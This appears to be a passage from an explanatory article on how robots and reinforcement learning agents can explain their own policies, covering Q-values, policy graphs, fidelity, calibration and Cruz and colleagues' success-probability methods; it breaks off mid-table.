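# Can a robot learn to explain its own policy? Introspection-based and learning-based explanation

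## What it means for a robot to explain its own policy

Explainable robotics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build robots that can give people reasons for what they do. The need grew once robots began to learn their behaviour from experience. An engineer who has written a robot's rules by hand can point to the line of code behind a left turn. A neural network has no such line, since it stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, but a person nearby may still want to know why the robot turned left.

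Research on explaining agents that learn by trial and error is called explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. Much of that work studies a trained agent from outside. A narrower question is whether the agent can explain itself, either by learning a model of its own behaviour or by reporting numbers it already uses to make decisions.

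### States, rewards and Q-values

A robot might be in a corridor, three steps from a charging point. Its *state* describes its situation at one moment, which here is just the tile it stands on. Its *actions* are to roll forward, roll back, stay put or plug in. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The rule can always pick the same action in a given state ("on this tile, roll forward") or can give each action a probability ("roll forward nine times in ten, otherwise stay put").

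In reinforcement learning nobody writes this rule down. The designer chooses a *reward*, a number that the robot receives after each action, and a learning procedure adjusts the policy so that the total grows. Say the robot gets 1 for plugging in and 0 for everything else. Later reward counts for less: for each step of delay the procedure multiplies it by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written gamma (γ). The *Q-value* of an action is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

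Q(s, a) = average of [ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The average is taken over all random outcomes.

If gamma is 0.9, rolling forward has a Q-value of 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729, because the robot rolls forward three times without reward and then earns 1 for plugging in on its next move. Staying put first delays that reward by one step and gives 0.9⁴, about 0.656. Rolling back first delays it by two steps and gives about 0.590. A robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value therefore rolls forward.

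The robot has to learn these numbers. In Q-learning, the estimates can all start at zero. After every move, the robot shifts its estimate for that move a little towards a target, which is the reward just received plus gamma times the best estimate in the next state. The first successful plug-in raises only the estimate for plugging in. On later runs, the estimate for the move before it rises towards nine tenths of that value, and each earlier move along the corridor then rises towards nine tenths of the estimate for the move after it.

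The robot's owner asks why it rolled forward and gets the answer "because its Q-value is 0.729". The answer is correct, since the Q-value did determine the choice, but it is useless to the owner. A certain reward of 1 after three steps of delay gives 0.729, but so does an 81 per cent chance of a reward of 1 after a single step, because 0.9 × 0.81 is also 0.729. Doubling the reward to 2 would double every Q-value without changing the robot's behaviour. The figure also looks like a probability, although this robot is certain to reach the charger. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint in *Explainable robotic systems*, using the example of a robot that goes left because left has a Q-value of −0.181. A listener without training in the field can't tell whether that value is the best available, though it may be.

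Some agents have no Q-values to report. Many driving models and language models learn largely by imitating examples, and their policy is a network that maps an input directly to an output. One could instead read out the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

### Learning a model or reading a signal

In learning-based methods, the agent also learns a *self-model* of its behaviour or its prospects. The corridor robot could keep a second table that records, for every tile and action, how often it ended up plugged in. In introspection-based methods, the agent reads an *introspective signal*, a quantity already in its decision process, and converts it into something a person can use. The word "introspection" comes from psychology, where it means examining one's own thoughts, but applying it to robots implies nothing about consciousness. Cruz and colleagues use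 the terms "learning-based" and "introspection-based" for methods of estimating a robot's chance of success.

The introspective route can, for example, convert a Q-value into a number of steps. If the agent's only reward is R, at the end of the task, then Q is roughly R × γⁿ, where n is the number of steps of delay, so n = log(Q/R) / log(γ). For a Q-value of 0.729, n is 3, and the robot can report "three steps from charging", which anyone can understand. But the conversion assumes that chance plays no part. For the single step with an 81 per cent chance, the formula also returns three steps, so the report would be wrong even though the Q-value was right.

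The two families of methods go wrong in different ways. A self-model can cover information that the Q-values don't record, but it is separate from the policy and can be wrong about it. An introspective signal is part of the decision process, and errors arise when someone translates it into an explanation.

Some systems combine introspection and learning. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) train a table of expected future states alongside the Q-values, updating both together. The table requires additional learning, but its updates depend on the agent's own choice of best next action. They train it because the expected future states cannot in general be recovered from a Q-value afterwards. If two routes earn the same reward, the same Q-value fits both, so analysing it later cannot reveal which route the agent was heading for.

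### What an explanation may claim

If the robot has rolled forward, one way to explain this is to describe what it does in general, as in "this robot takes the shortest way to the charger". This claim covers the whole policy, and an observer can confirm or refute it by watching the robot on many runs. Most of the literature explains whole policies. Saulières counts 176 works that do so, against 90 that explain single actions.

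An explanation can instead state what the agent expects to happen, such as "it will be plugged in after three more moves". Among the works on single actions, 31 do this. Yau and colleagues defend the approach with an estimate by the psychologist Malle that around 70 per cent of everyday explanations refer to what somebody intended. They state that they aim to recover the expected future on which the agent's values are based, and do not try to explain the internal computation that attached a particular value to an action.

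*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Josephson and Josephson's definition of an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". If somebody explains that the robot rolled forward because its camera picked up the charger's light, it must also be true that the robot would have done something else without the light. Saulières lists 54 works that try to identify which features of a situation led to an action.

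An explanation can easily summarize and forecast a robot's behavior correctly but get the cause wrong. If a robot has learned to follow a strip of tape that leads to the charger, "it goes to the charger" is a true summary and "it will arrive" is a true forecast, but "it moved because it saw the light" is false. Nobody will notice the error until somebody moves the tape.

### True, convincing and calibrated

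*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what actually determines the agent's actions. Many papers call this faithfulness. For the robot just described, "it heads for the light" has low fidelity because the robot is actually following the tape. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is true of the policy. A visitor who has not noticed the tape will probably find the light explanation plausible.

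Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with an accurate one. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with none. They also imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted words go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

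Fidelity also has a narrower meaning, which Jacovi and Goldberg record. When the explanation is itself a small model that can make decisions, such as a list of rules, some researchers define its fidelity as the share of the original agent's decisions that it reproduces. This share is easy to measure but can mislead. The rule "head for the light" reproduces every move of the tape-following robot, and so scores 100 per cent, as long as the tape and the light lie in the same direction.

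Perfect fidelity is probably out of reach for any complex agent, because an explanation short enough to read leaves something out and so will be wrong on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure fidelity as a matter of degree, for a given task or range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes how to do this as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and have to rely on proxy measures, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

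Saulières argues that every method should at least be tested in a user study, and finds that only 55 of 238 papers ran one. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not have needed it. Both positions seem right, because a user study can establish that people understand an explanation and find it useful, but not that the explanation is true.

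A *rationalization* is an explanation produced to sound reasonable, without access to what caused the action. Given a picture of the corridor, a text generator that has learned from human commentary might write "the battery was running low" without having read the robot's battery level or its policy. The explanation may be right by chance, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nothing in such a generator's training guarantees it.

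A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after training, from an agent not built to give one. An example is a small decision tree fitted to the recorded moves of the finished corridor robot. *TREX* (2026) contrasts this with intrinsic explanation, where the designer restricts the policy from the start to a form that people can read, such as a decision tree that chooses the robot's moves. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

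A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason an agent chose one action over a named alternative. The corridor robot could explain that it moved forward rather than back because rolling back would have delayed charging by two steps. In an example from Cruz and colleagues, a robot arm that sorts objects grabbed one because that gave a 59 per cent chance of sorting them all, compared with 38 per cent for moving left.

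Percentages like these can be judged by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated robot that reports a 70 per cent chance of reaching its charger should reach it about 70 times in every 100 such reports. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast may lack fidelity, because the module that produces it may have no influence on what the robot does. A robot can also explain its choice truthfully while misinforming its owner about its chances of success, if it acts on a wildly optimistic estimate and reports that same estimate.

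### Why an agent is not automatically an authority on itself

A machine is the best source to ask about its own actions only if the part that explains them receives information from the part that performs them, although people tend to assume that whoever performed an action is the best one to ask about it.

It can fail in people as well. In split-brain patients, surgery has cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research, describes experiments in which researchers showed written commands only to the right half of one such patient's brain, then asked him aloud why he had done what he did. When the command was "stand up", he stood and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch." The spoken answers came from the left half of his brain, which had not seen the commands.

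Healthy people sometimes do something similar. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Researchers dispute how widely such results apply. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no access to their higher mental processes, but Wilson later accepted that this claim had gone too far.

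Researchers can check a language model's explanation against its internal computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such examples to copy. Claude's explanations do sometimes match its computation. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the researchers found the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64, in its internal activity.

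Robots can be designed with this division. In one method from Cruz and colleagues, the robot keeps two tables, one for selecting actions and one only for explaining them. The explanatory table may be accurate, but its accuracy needs checking because the robot doesn't use it to choose actions.

### Questions to put to any self-explaining robot

Self-explaining systems differ a good deal in what they provide, and their descriptions do not always make this clear. The answers to four questions show how they differ.

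1. What does the system model? It may be the agent's habits, its expected future or the cause of a single choice, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for another.
2. Does the explained quantity drive the action? The Q-value of 0.729 does, in a robot that picks the highest. A tally of past successes does not, unless the policy consults it.
3. Could an outsider have built the same explanation? Anyone with a camera and a notebook can count how often the corridor robot reaches its charger. Reading its Q-values takes *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that the agent can use and an observer of its behaviour cannot.
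4. How did the researchers check it? They may have asked users, compared the output with recorded behaviour, or made an *intervention*, which means changing the supposed cause on purpose to see whether the action changes too. For the robot that follows tape, only moving the tape or the light would settle the matter.

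## Robots that build a model of their controller by watching it run

A robot's *controller* is the program that carries out its policy. One way to explain the policy is to record what the controller does as it runs, then summarise the records in words. Much of the later work of this kind builds on a system that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017. An older program called Debrief reran past decisions rather than only recording them.

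### Debrief: running a decision again

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes how Debrief explains the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission, the user picks a line from a summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and asks for the reason.

Debrief reconstructs the situation at the time of the decision from records it stored during the flight. It disconnects the pilot's decision procedure from the flight simulator and runs the procedure on a copy of that situation to check that it makes the same choice. Debrief then removes facts from the copy one at a time. If the procedure chooses a different action, the missing fact mattered to the decision.

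For the weapons decision, this took seven reruns. Two showed that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five showed which facts about it mattered, including that the pilot knew it was hostile and had permission to engage. Debrief also reports what the pilot might have done in slightly different circumstances, which here was to fly closer. It stores what it learns from each rerun, so explaining similar decisions later takes fewer reruns.

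Each removal is an intervention on the procedure that made the decision, so Debrief's answers are about causes, though they can be incomplete. Johnson reports that Debrief may miss a reason that is the absence of something, unless the programmers store an explicit value such as "unknown" in its place. Removing facts one at a time can also hide a reason when another would have led to the same decision. If a radar reading and a radio message were each enough, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

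US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried the system. Johnson writes that they found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, but he gives no figures. The fighter pilots often wanted to know why the simulated pilot believed something, so he added a type of question about beliefs.

### From running code to a sentence

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that learns a model of the controller from a log, without rerunning decisions. A programmer first marks the functions in the robot's code that count as actions and the variables that describe its state. Each time a marked function runs, the system records the action and the state before and after it.

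These records form a graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow from one state to the next. If the robot has taken different actions in the same state, the model keeps only the most frequent one.

A graph of raw variable values would mean little to most people, so the system also needs *predicates*, which are yes/no tests on a state. Somebody has to write each predicate and attach a phrase to it, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". The system can then describe any set of states by the predicates that are true or false in it.

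Suppose the corridor robot has two predicates, C1 for "the battery is low" and C2 for "there is an obstacle ahead", and somebody asks when it rolls forward. The system looks up the usual action for each combination:

| C1: battery low | C2: obstacle ahead | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | roll forward |
| no | no | roll forward |
| yes | yes | wait |
| no | yes | wait |

The answer taken directly from the table is "(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)", which means the robot rolls forward when its battery is low and there is no obstacle, or when its battery is not low and there is no obstacle. This is correct but clumsy, and with ten predicates it would be unreadable.

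The system shortens such descriptions with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas. The algorithm merges two combinations that differ in exactly one predicate, dropping that predicate. Here the two rows for rolling forward differ only in C1, so they merge into "not C2". With more predicates, the algorithm keeps merging until no pairs are left, then picks the smallest set of merged terms that covers all the original rows. The robot can now answer, "I roll forward when there is no obstacle ahead."

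This last step loses no information, because the short formula is true in exactly the same rows as the long one. If the answer misdescribes the robot, the error came from the log, the choice of predicates or the decision to keep one action per state.

### Three kinds of question

The system answers questions built on three templates. One is "When do you…?", which the system answers by collecting the states in which the robot usually takes the named action and finding a short description that separates them from other states.

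"Why didn't you…?" asks for a contrastive explanation. The system compares the robot's present state with nearby states in which it would usually have taken the action, and reports the difference. The fewer predicates differ between two states, the nearer they are. If the corridor robot is waiting, the nearest state in which it rolls forward may differ only in having no obstacle ahead, so the system answers that there is an obstacle ahead.

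When a person asks "What will you do when…?", the system finds the states that match the situation described and reports the robot's usual actions in them.

One of Hayes and Shah's sample answers explains a conveyor belt's behaviour in terms of the stock feed signal. A worker who hears this can check the signal without reading any code. The answer is useful because somebody had already named that part of the program's state in words that workers recognise.

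### Three test domains

Hayes and Shah tried the system on very different controllers. In a delivery task on a grid, the robot had learned a table of action values by reinforcement learning, and the system built its model from 250 observed actions. A typical answer is that the robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part.

The second controller was a neural network for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A network has no readable rules, so a summary from logs is more useful here than for the other controllers. The third was a set of rules that a programmer wrote by hand for a part-inspection robot. The summary could be compared with the code, although a person who can read the code needs the summary less.

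For cart-pole, Hayes and Shah compare the robot's summary with an expert's description, and the two do not fully agree. This kind of difference is hard to interpret. For example, the expert's rule might be "push right when the pole leans right", while the summary includes the exception "unless the cart is near the right edge". The exception may be real behavior that the expert overlooked, or it may reflect a coincidence in the log. The expert may also be describing how a sensible controller would balance a pole, which may differ from how this network does it. To check the exception, one would have to put the cart near the right edge with the pole leaning right, many times, and see what the network does.

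The evaluation did not include a user study, although the paper presents the system as a way to help non-experts diagnose faults. It also did not measure how often the model agreed with the controller in new situations. The three demonstrations show that one procedure can produce readable summaries for hand-written rules, value tables and neural networks.

### How the summary can go wrong

Hayes and Shah treat errors in a description as false positives and false negatives. False positives are states the description covers where the robot does not take the action, and false negatives are states it leaves out where the robot does. Suppose the description is "I roll forward when the light is on." If the light is on in 100 logged states and the robot rolled forward in 90 of them, the other 10 are false positives. If the robot also rolled forward in 20 states with the light off, those are false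 negatives. Adding conditions could remove both kinds of error, but the sentence would soon be too long to use.

This count misses some errors because the model keeps only the most frequent action in each state. If the robot rolls forward on 55 of 100 visits to a state and waits on the other 45, the model stores "roll forward". The summary can then agree perfectly with the model but be wrong about what the robot did on those 45 visits. Such states occur when the policy chooses at random or depends on something the marked variables leave out.

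A short log may also miss rare situations, where faults often show up. A situation that comes up once in every 100 moves has about an 8 per cent chance of never appearing in 250 independent moves. For one that comes up once in every 500 moves, the chance is about 61 per cent. Successive moves of a real robot resemble each other, so the true chance of missing a situation is probably higher.

The most serious limit is that someone has to write the predicates. Without a predicate for tape, a summary of the tape-following robot can only mention the light. Even with one, the summary could not show which of the two the robot follows, because the tape and the light coincide in every record. Debrief's method could show this by deleting the tape from a stored situation and running the decision again.

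It also makes little difference that the robot produces the summary itself, since anyone with the same log and predicates could build the same model without privileged access to the robot's decisions. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024), in *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour*, present a software library that builds such graphs and propose using it to explain opaque agents and even human players.

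### The same questions for a team of robots

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study much the same questions for teams of robots and test their answers on people. Each robot acts on what it can see around it, and the robots share no clock, so the logs may not show whether one robot finished task B before two others finished task C.

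The method draws a diagram of the task order for each run. The explanation uses "must" where the order is certain and "may" where it is not. A typical answer is that robots 2 and 4 can complete task C only once task A is complete, and that task B may also need to be complete. The method again uses Quine-McCluskey for simplification, and the work this takes rises steeply with the number of predicates. Under Boggess and colleagues' worst-case formula, ten predicates require about 26,000 units of work and twenty require more than a billion.

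For comparison, they applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and pooled the results. In the largest version of each of four simulated tasks, the pooled answers to "when" questions contained between 20 and 267 conditions. The new method gave 11 to 24 conditions in three of the tasks. In the fourth, a warehouse with four robots, it gave 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions, and nobody could use that answer as an explanation. Some of the length of the pooled answers comes from the pooling itself, which Hayes and Shah never proposed.

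In the study of explanations, 21 people used both kinds of explanation to predict what a search-and-rescue team would do. They answered significantly more questions of all three types correctly with the new explanations, and rated them higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. Boggess and colleagues also prove that each diagram preserves the task order in the log of the run it came from, though another run of the same policies may produce a different diagram.

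### Letting an algorithm group the states

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Hayes and Shah's explanations rest on variables and functions that an operator has to pick out. Their alternative groups the states automatically. It first sorts logged states by the action the policy takes in them. Within each group it then measures how much each yes/no feature matters to the agent's own estimate of future reward from a state:

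importance = (average value with the feature off − average value with it on) × √(share of states with it off × share with it on)

If a door is open in half the states, and the average value is 0.9 with the door open and 0.5 with it closed, the size of the door feature's importance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The algorithm splits the group with the most important feature in two, and repeats until no feature's importance in any group exceeds a chosen threshold. The computation required grows with the square of the number of features, far more slowly than with Quine-McCluskey.

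This graph uses the value estimate, an introspective signal that an observer with only a camera would not have. But Topin and Veloso say only that the agent probably treats states with similar values alike, and states with equal values can lead to different destinations. People also still have to supply the features.

The CAPS system (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) groups states with a decision tree and adds descriptions in ordinary language. But automatic grouping can produce categories that people don't recognise. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "sugar high" and "sugar low", separated at a number chosen to suit the tree.

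### Scoring a graph against the agent

Researchers now call these models *policy graphs* and have several ways of scoring their fidelity. *Surrogate* is the usual name for a simple model that stands in for the original policy. *ReShap* (2026) uses fidelity in the narrower sense of the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. This measure gives every state equal weight, although the most important states may be few.

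Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues show how this can mislead with an imaginary agent at a traffic light. The agent gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. Green appears about 5 per cent of the time. The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it goes left, right or down at random. One graph groups red with yellow, and another groups green with yellow. The second graph cannot represent the one decision that earns a reward, going up on green, because it does not distinguish green from yellow.

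They score both graphs by *action entropy*, which measures how uncertain the next action is, given the graph's state. Lower is better, and zero means the state determines the action. The graph that isolates green scores 0.89 and the one that hides it scores 0.71, so the wrong graph gets the better score. Keeping only the most frequent action would make matters worse. Yellow is far more common than green, so the second graph would show the agent going left on both.

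Another test is to build a surrogate agent that picks its actions from the graph's recorded probabilities, and compare its reward with the original agent's. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. In one layout, where a counter separates the agents, an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player averaged 107.99 points together with that partner.

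With predicates for what the agent was holding, the state of the pots and the way to each item, the surrogate's score differed from the original's by 107.99, so it apparently delivered no soup. Adding a predicate for what the partner was holding changed nothing. Replacing it with a predicate for where the partner was standing shrank the gap to 0.61, so whether the graph captured a working policy seems to have depended on that predicate.

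Action entropy did not predict the surrogate's failure. It was 1.57 with the partner's held item and 1.65 with the partner's position, which slightly favoured the graph whose surrogate failed. Comparing rewards is also an incomplete test, because two agents can earn the same reward in different ways. When a surrogate earns more than the original, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph may have captured a different policy.

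None of these scores establishes the cause of an action. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs from an agent's recorded behaviour. It states that its models are meant to match the policy over the collected runs, not to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

### Adding intentions to the graph

A list of conditions is often not the explanation people want. If somebody asks why a cart moved left, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues would expect the answer to mention the goal of keeping the pole upright. Their policy graphs therefore include *desires*, which are a person's guesses about what the agent is trying to do. Each desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it in those states. For example, an agent holding soup and facing the delivery counter can fulfil the desire to deliver by putting the soup down.

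The agent's *intention* towards a desire *d* in state *s* is the probability, according to the graph, that it will go on to fulfil it:

I(s) = sum over all paths from *s* to a state where *d* can be fulfilled of [ probability of the path × probability of the fulfilling action at its end ]

Suppose the corridor robot's graph shows it moving from its present tile to the charger 70 per cent of the time and otherwise leaving for good. At the charger it plugs in 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves. Its intention to charge is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The system attributes an intention only when this value is above a threshold the user sets, so it would attribute the intention to charge at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

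At a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributed an intention to one trained agent in the divided kitchen 77 per cent of the time, and an attributed intention had a 91 per cent chance of being fulfilled. In a simpler kitchen, the graph attributed an intention to agents that specialised in delivering soup only 15 per cent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

The fulfilment figure calls for some caution because it averages only intention values that have already passed the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it cannot fall below 50 per cent. It also comes from the graph's own probabilities, so it misses whatever the predicates leave out. An agent that acted completely at random also scored highly, because in a few cramped positions random moves eventually fulfil a desire. Only the other figure distinguished the random agent, because the agent spent less than 0.1 per cent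 of its time in those positions. In the layout where a single predicate determined whether the surrogate worked, the intention figures hardly differed between the sets of predicates.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about twenty seconds each, without access to the controller. They described each moment by eleven features, such as speed, lane position and whether a pedestrian was nearby. They proposed both safe desires, such as keeping in lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. Using the graph, they could attribute an intention 75.7 per cent of the time, and the fulfilment figure was 92.0 per cent.

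Some of its errors came from the data. The recordings' map did not include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed every light was red. In one drive the map also lacked a stretch of lane divider, so the graph registered a lane change after the car had begun it.

A moment later in the same drive, another vehicle cut in without signalling and the car braked almost to a halt. The system's explanation for why the car would brake there was that braking furthered a change to the left lane, with a 20 per cent chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues think the car was more likely avoiding an obstacle or making an emergency stop, but neither was on their list of desires.

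## Three ways for a robot to estimate its chance of success

A policy graph can describe a robot only with predicates that somebody has written. Cruz and colleagues avoid this limitation by basing every explanation on one number, the probability that an action will lead to success.

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that turns right while crossing a set of rooms, and somebody asks it why. The robot could answer that turning right has a Q-value of 0.621, or that turning right gives it an 89.7 per cent chance of reaching the table. The percentage is calculated from the Q-value, and non-experts in the paper's trial rated such percentages as more useful.

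The 2020 paper describes three ways for a robot to estimate its chance of success as a percentage. The robot can count its past successes (memory-based), learn the probability while it trains (learning-based) or calculate it from the Q-value (introspection-based). All three methods help answer the questions "why did you do that?" and "why didn't you do something else?" The software produced only the numbers, and the researchers put them into sentences.

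### Counting past successes

Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the memory-based method. Training consists of *episodes*, each a single attempt at the task. In every episode the method goes through these steps:

1. Start an empty list.
2. After each move, write the state and action on the list, and add 1 to T(s, a), the number of times the robot has taken that action in that state.
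3. If the episode ends at the goal, go through the list and add 1 to S(s, a), the number of successes, for each entry.
4. Divide successes by the total: P(s, a) = S(s, a) / T(s, a).

If the corridor robot has rolled forward from its current tile 50 times, and 40 of those moves came in episodes that ended with it plugged in, its estimated chance of success for that move is 80 per cent.

Cruz (2023), in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, gives results for an agent on a three-by-four grid. In the starting square, going down had a Q-value of −0.181 and a 73.6 per cent chance of success. Going right had −0.411 and 65.6 per cent, while going up and going left each had −0.998 and zero. The Q-values rank the actions in the same order, but a lay person needs the percentages to see that going right was nearly as good as going down and that the other moves had no chance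 of success.

The count covers all of training, including early episodes when the robot still acted almost at random. Suppose the robot succeeds in half of its first 100 episodes and in 95 per cent of the next 200. For an action it takes once per episode, the method's estimate is 240 successes out of 300, or 80 per cent, although the robot now succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

Cruz and colleagues estimate that this method needs memory of roughly s × a × l × n, where s is the number of states, a the number of actions in each, l the average episode length and n the number of episodes. They conclude that it is unsuitable for most real robots. Their estimate looks too high, because their published algorithm empties the list at the start of each episode and so needs only two tables of counts and a record of the current episode. A more basic obstacle is that a robot with a camera almost never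 receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every total would be 1.

### Learning a second table

In the learning-based method, the robot keeps a table of P-values next to its table of Q-values. After each move it updates the P-value for that move:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α·[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the robot chooses there. The success flag φ (phi) is 1 if the move completes the task and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each update shifts the old estimate, and Cruz and colleagues used 0.3. When an episode ends, there is no next action, so P(s′, a′) counts as 0.

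Suppose all the corridor robot's P-values start at 0. The first time the robot plugs in, the P-value for plugging in rises to 0.3. On the next run, the move onto the charger's tile leads to an action with a P-value of 0.3, so the P-value for that move rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Plugging in then rises to 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51. If the robot always succeeds, every P-value along its route approaches 1.

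The Q-value update has the same form, but uses the reward in place of φ and multiplies the next value by gamma. The P-table update has no gamma because a probability of success should not be discounted for distance from the goal.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves a general form of this principle. If the learning is ideal, one-step updates recover the probability of success at every moment of a task, even though feedback comes only at the end.

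A P-table has as many entries as the Q-table, so it doubles the memory the robot needs, but it doesn't grow as training continues. Keeping the tables separate lets a designer add rewards that speed up learning, such as small bonuses for getting closer to the goal, without changing what the P-values mean.

But the policy never consults the P-table, and an outsider who recorded the robot's states, actions and outcomes could build the same one.

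### Converting the Q-value

The introspection-based method stores nothing extra. It starts by converting the Q-value into a distance in steps, n = log(Q/R) / log(γ), where R is the reward for completing the task. Cruz and colleagues then turn the distance into an estimated probability:

P̂ = (1 − σ) × [½ × log₁₀(Q/R) + 1]

Here σ (sigma) is the probability that a move goes astray, and the designer has to supply it. The method replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. For a Q-value of 0.621, with R at 1 and σ at 0, the logarithm is about −0.207. Adding 1 to half of that gives 0.897, the 89.7 per cent in the robot's answer.

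The distance does not itself imply a probability, so Cruz and colleagues chose the base-10 logarithm, the ½ and the added 1 to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods and give plausible values.

Gamma does not appear in the final formula, but it still affects the estimate through the Q-value. With a gamma of 0.9, each extra step takes about 2.3 percentage points off the reported chance, so a robot 44 steps from its goal reports zero. With a gamma of 0.99, each step takes off about 0.2 points. The corridor robot always reaches its charger, but from three steps away it would report a 93 per cent chance with a gamma of 0.9 and 99 per cent with a gamma of 0.99.

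The formula also treats chance crudely. If a robot learns in a place where moves sometimes lead to an unintended state, its Q-values are already lower for that reason, and the formula then multiplies them by 1 − σ as well. It applies this factor only once, whether the goal is one move away or twenty. Cruz and colleagues note that in the real world σ may also differ from one state to another.

The formula has an advantage in fidelity over a P-table, which can rank actions differently from their Q-values. A logarithm rises with its input, so the formula gives the highest percentage to the action with the highest Q-value, though the limits at 0 and 1 can create ties.

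Suppose a robot can take a short route, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time after one step of delay, or a long route, which always succeeds after five. With a gamma of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the short route has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the long one has 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the robot takes the short route. An accurate P-table gives 90 per cent for the short route and 100 per cent for the long one, so the explanation "I went this way because it has the better chance of success" would be false. With σ at 0, the introspective formula gives 95 per cent for the short route and 89 per cent for the long one. These estimates rank the routes in the same order as the policy, but both are wrong.

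### The six-room test

Cruz and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated building. A robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two symmetrical routes lead there through the four rooms in between. Each of these rooms also has an exit that ends the episode in failure. In every room the robot can go through the left door, go through the right door or stay where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the building.

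They trained 20 robots for 300 episodes each, with a gamma of 0.9, and averaged the results. The robots chose their actions partly at random, favouring those with higher Q-values.

After 50 episodes, the memory-based chances of success from room 0 were 70.46 per cent for going right, 64.24 per cent for staying and 48.09 per cent for going left. A robot asked then would have said that going right had the best chance. But the routes are symmetrical, so the difference came from what the robots had happened to explore first. By the end of training, the three actions had similar chances, close to 90 per cent with the learning-based method. Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation from early in training may sound coherent but be wrong, and lead people to trust a robot that does not deserve it.

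In another version of the experiment, one move in ten did not go as intended. This time the robots explored the left route first, and after 50 episodes the memory-based estimates of the chance of success were 68.99 per cent for left, 58.65 per cent for staying and 51.02 per cent for right.

To measure how far the methods agreed, Cruz and colleagues took the memory-based estimates as a baseline and computed the *mean squared error* of the others, which is their average squared gap from the baseline. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, since 0.1 squared is 0.01. As a control, they also measured the error of the baseline with 20 per cent random noise added.

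| Version and method | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness: learning-based | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
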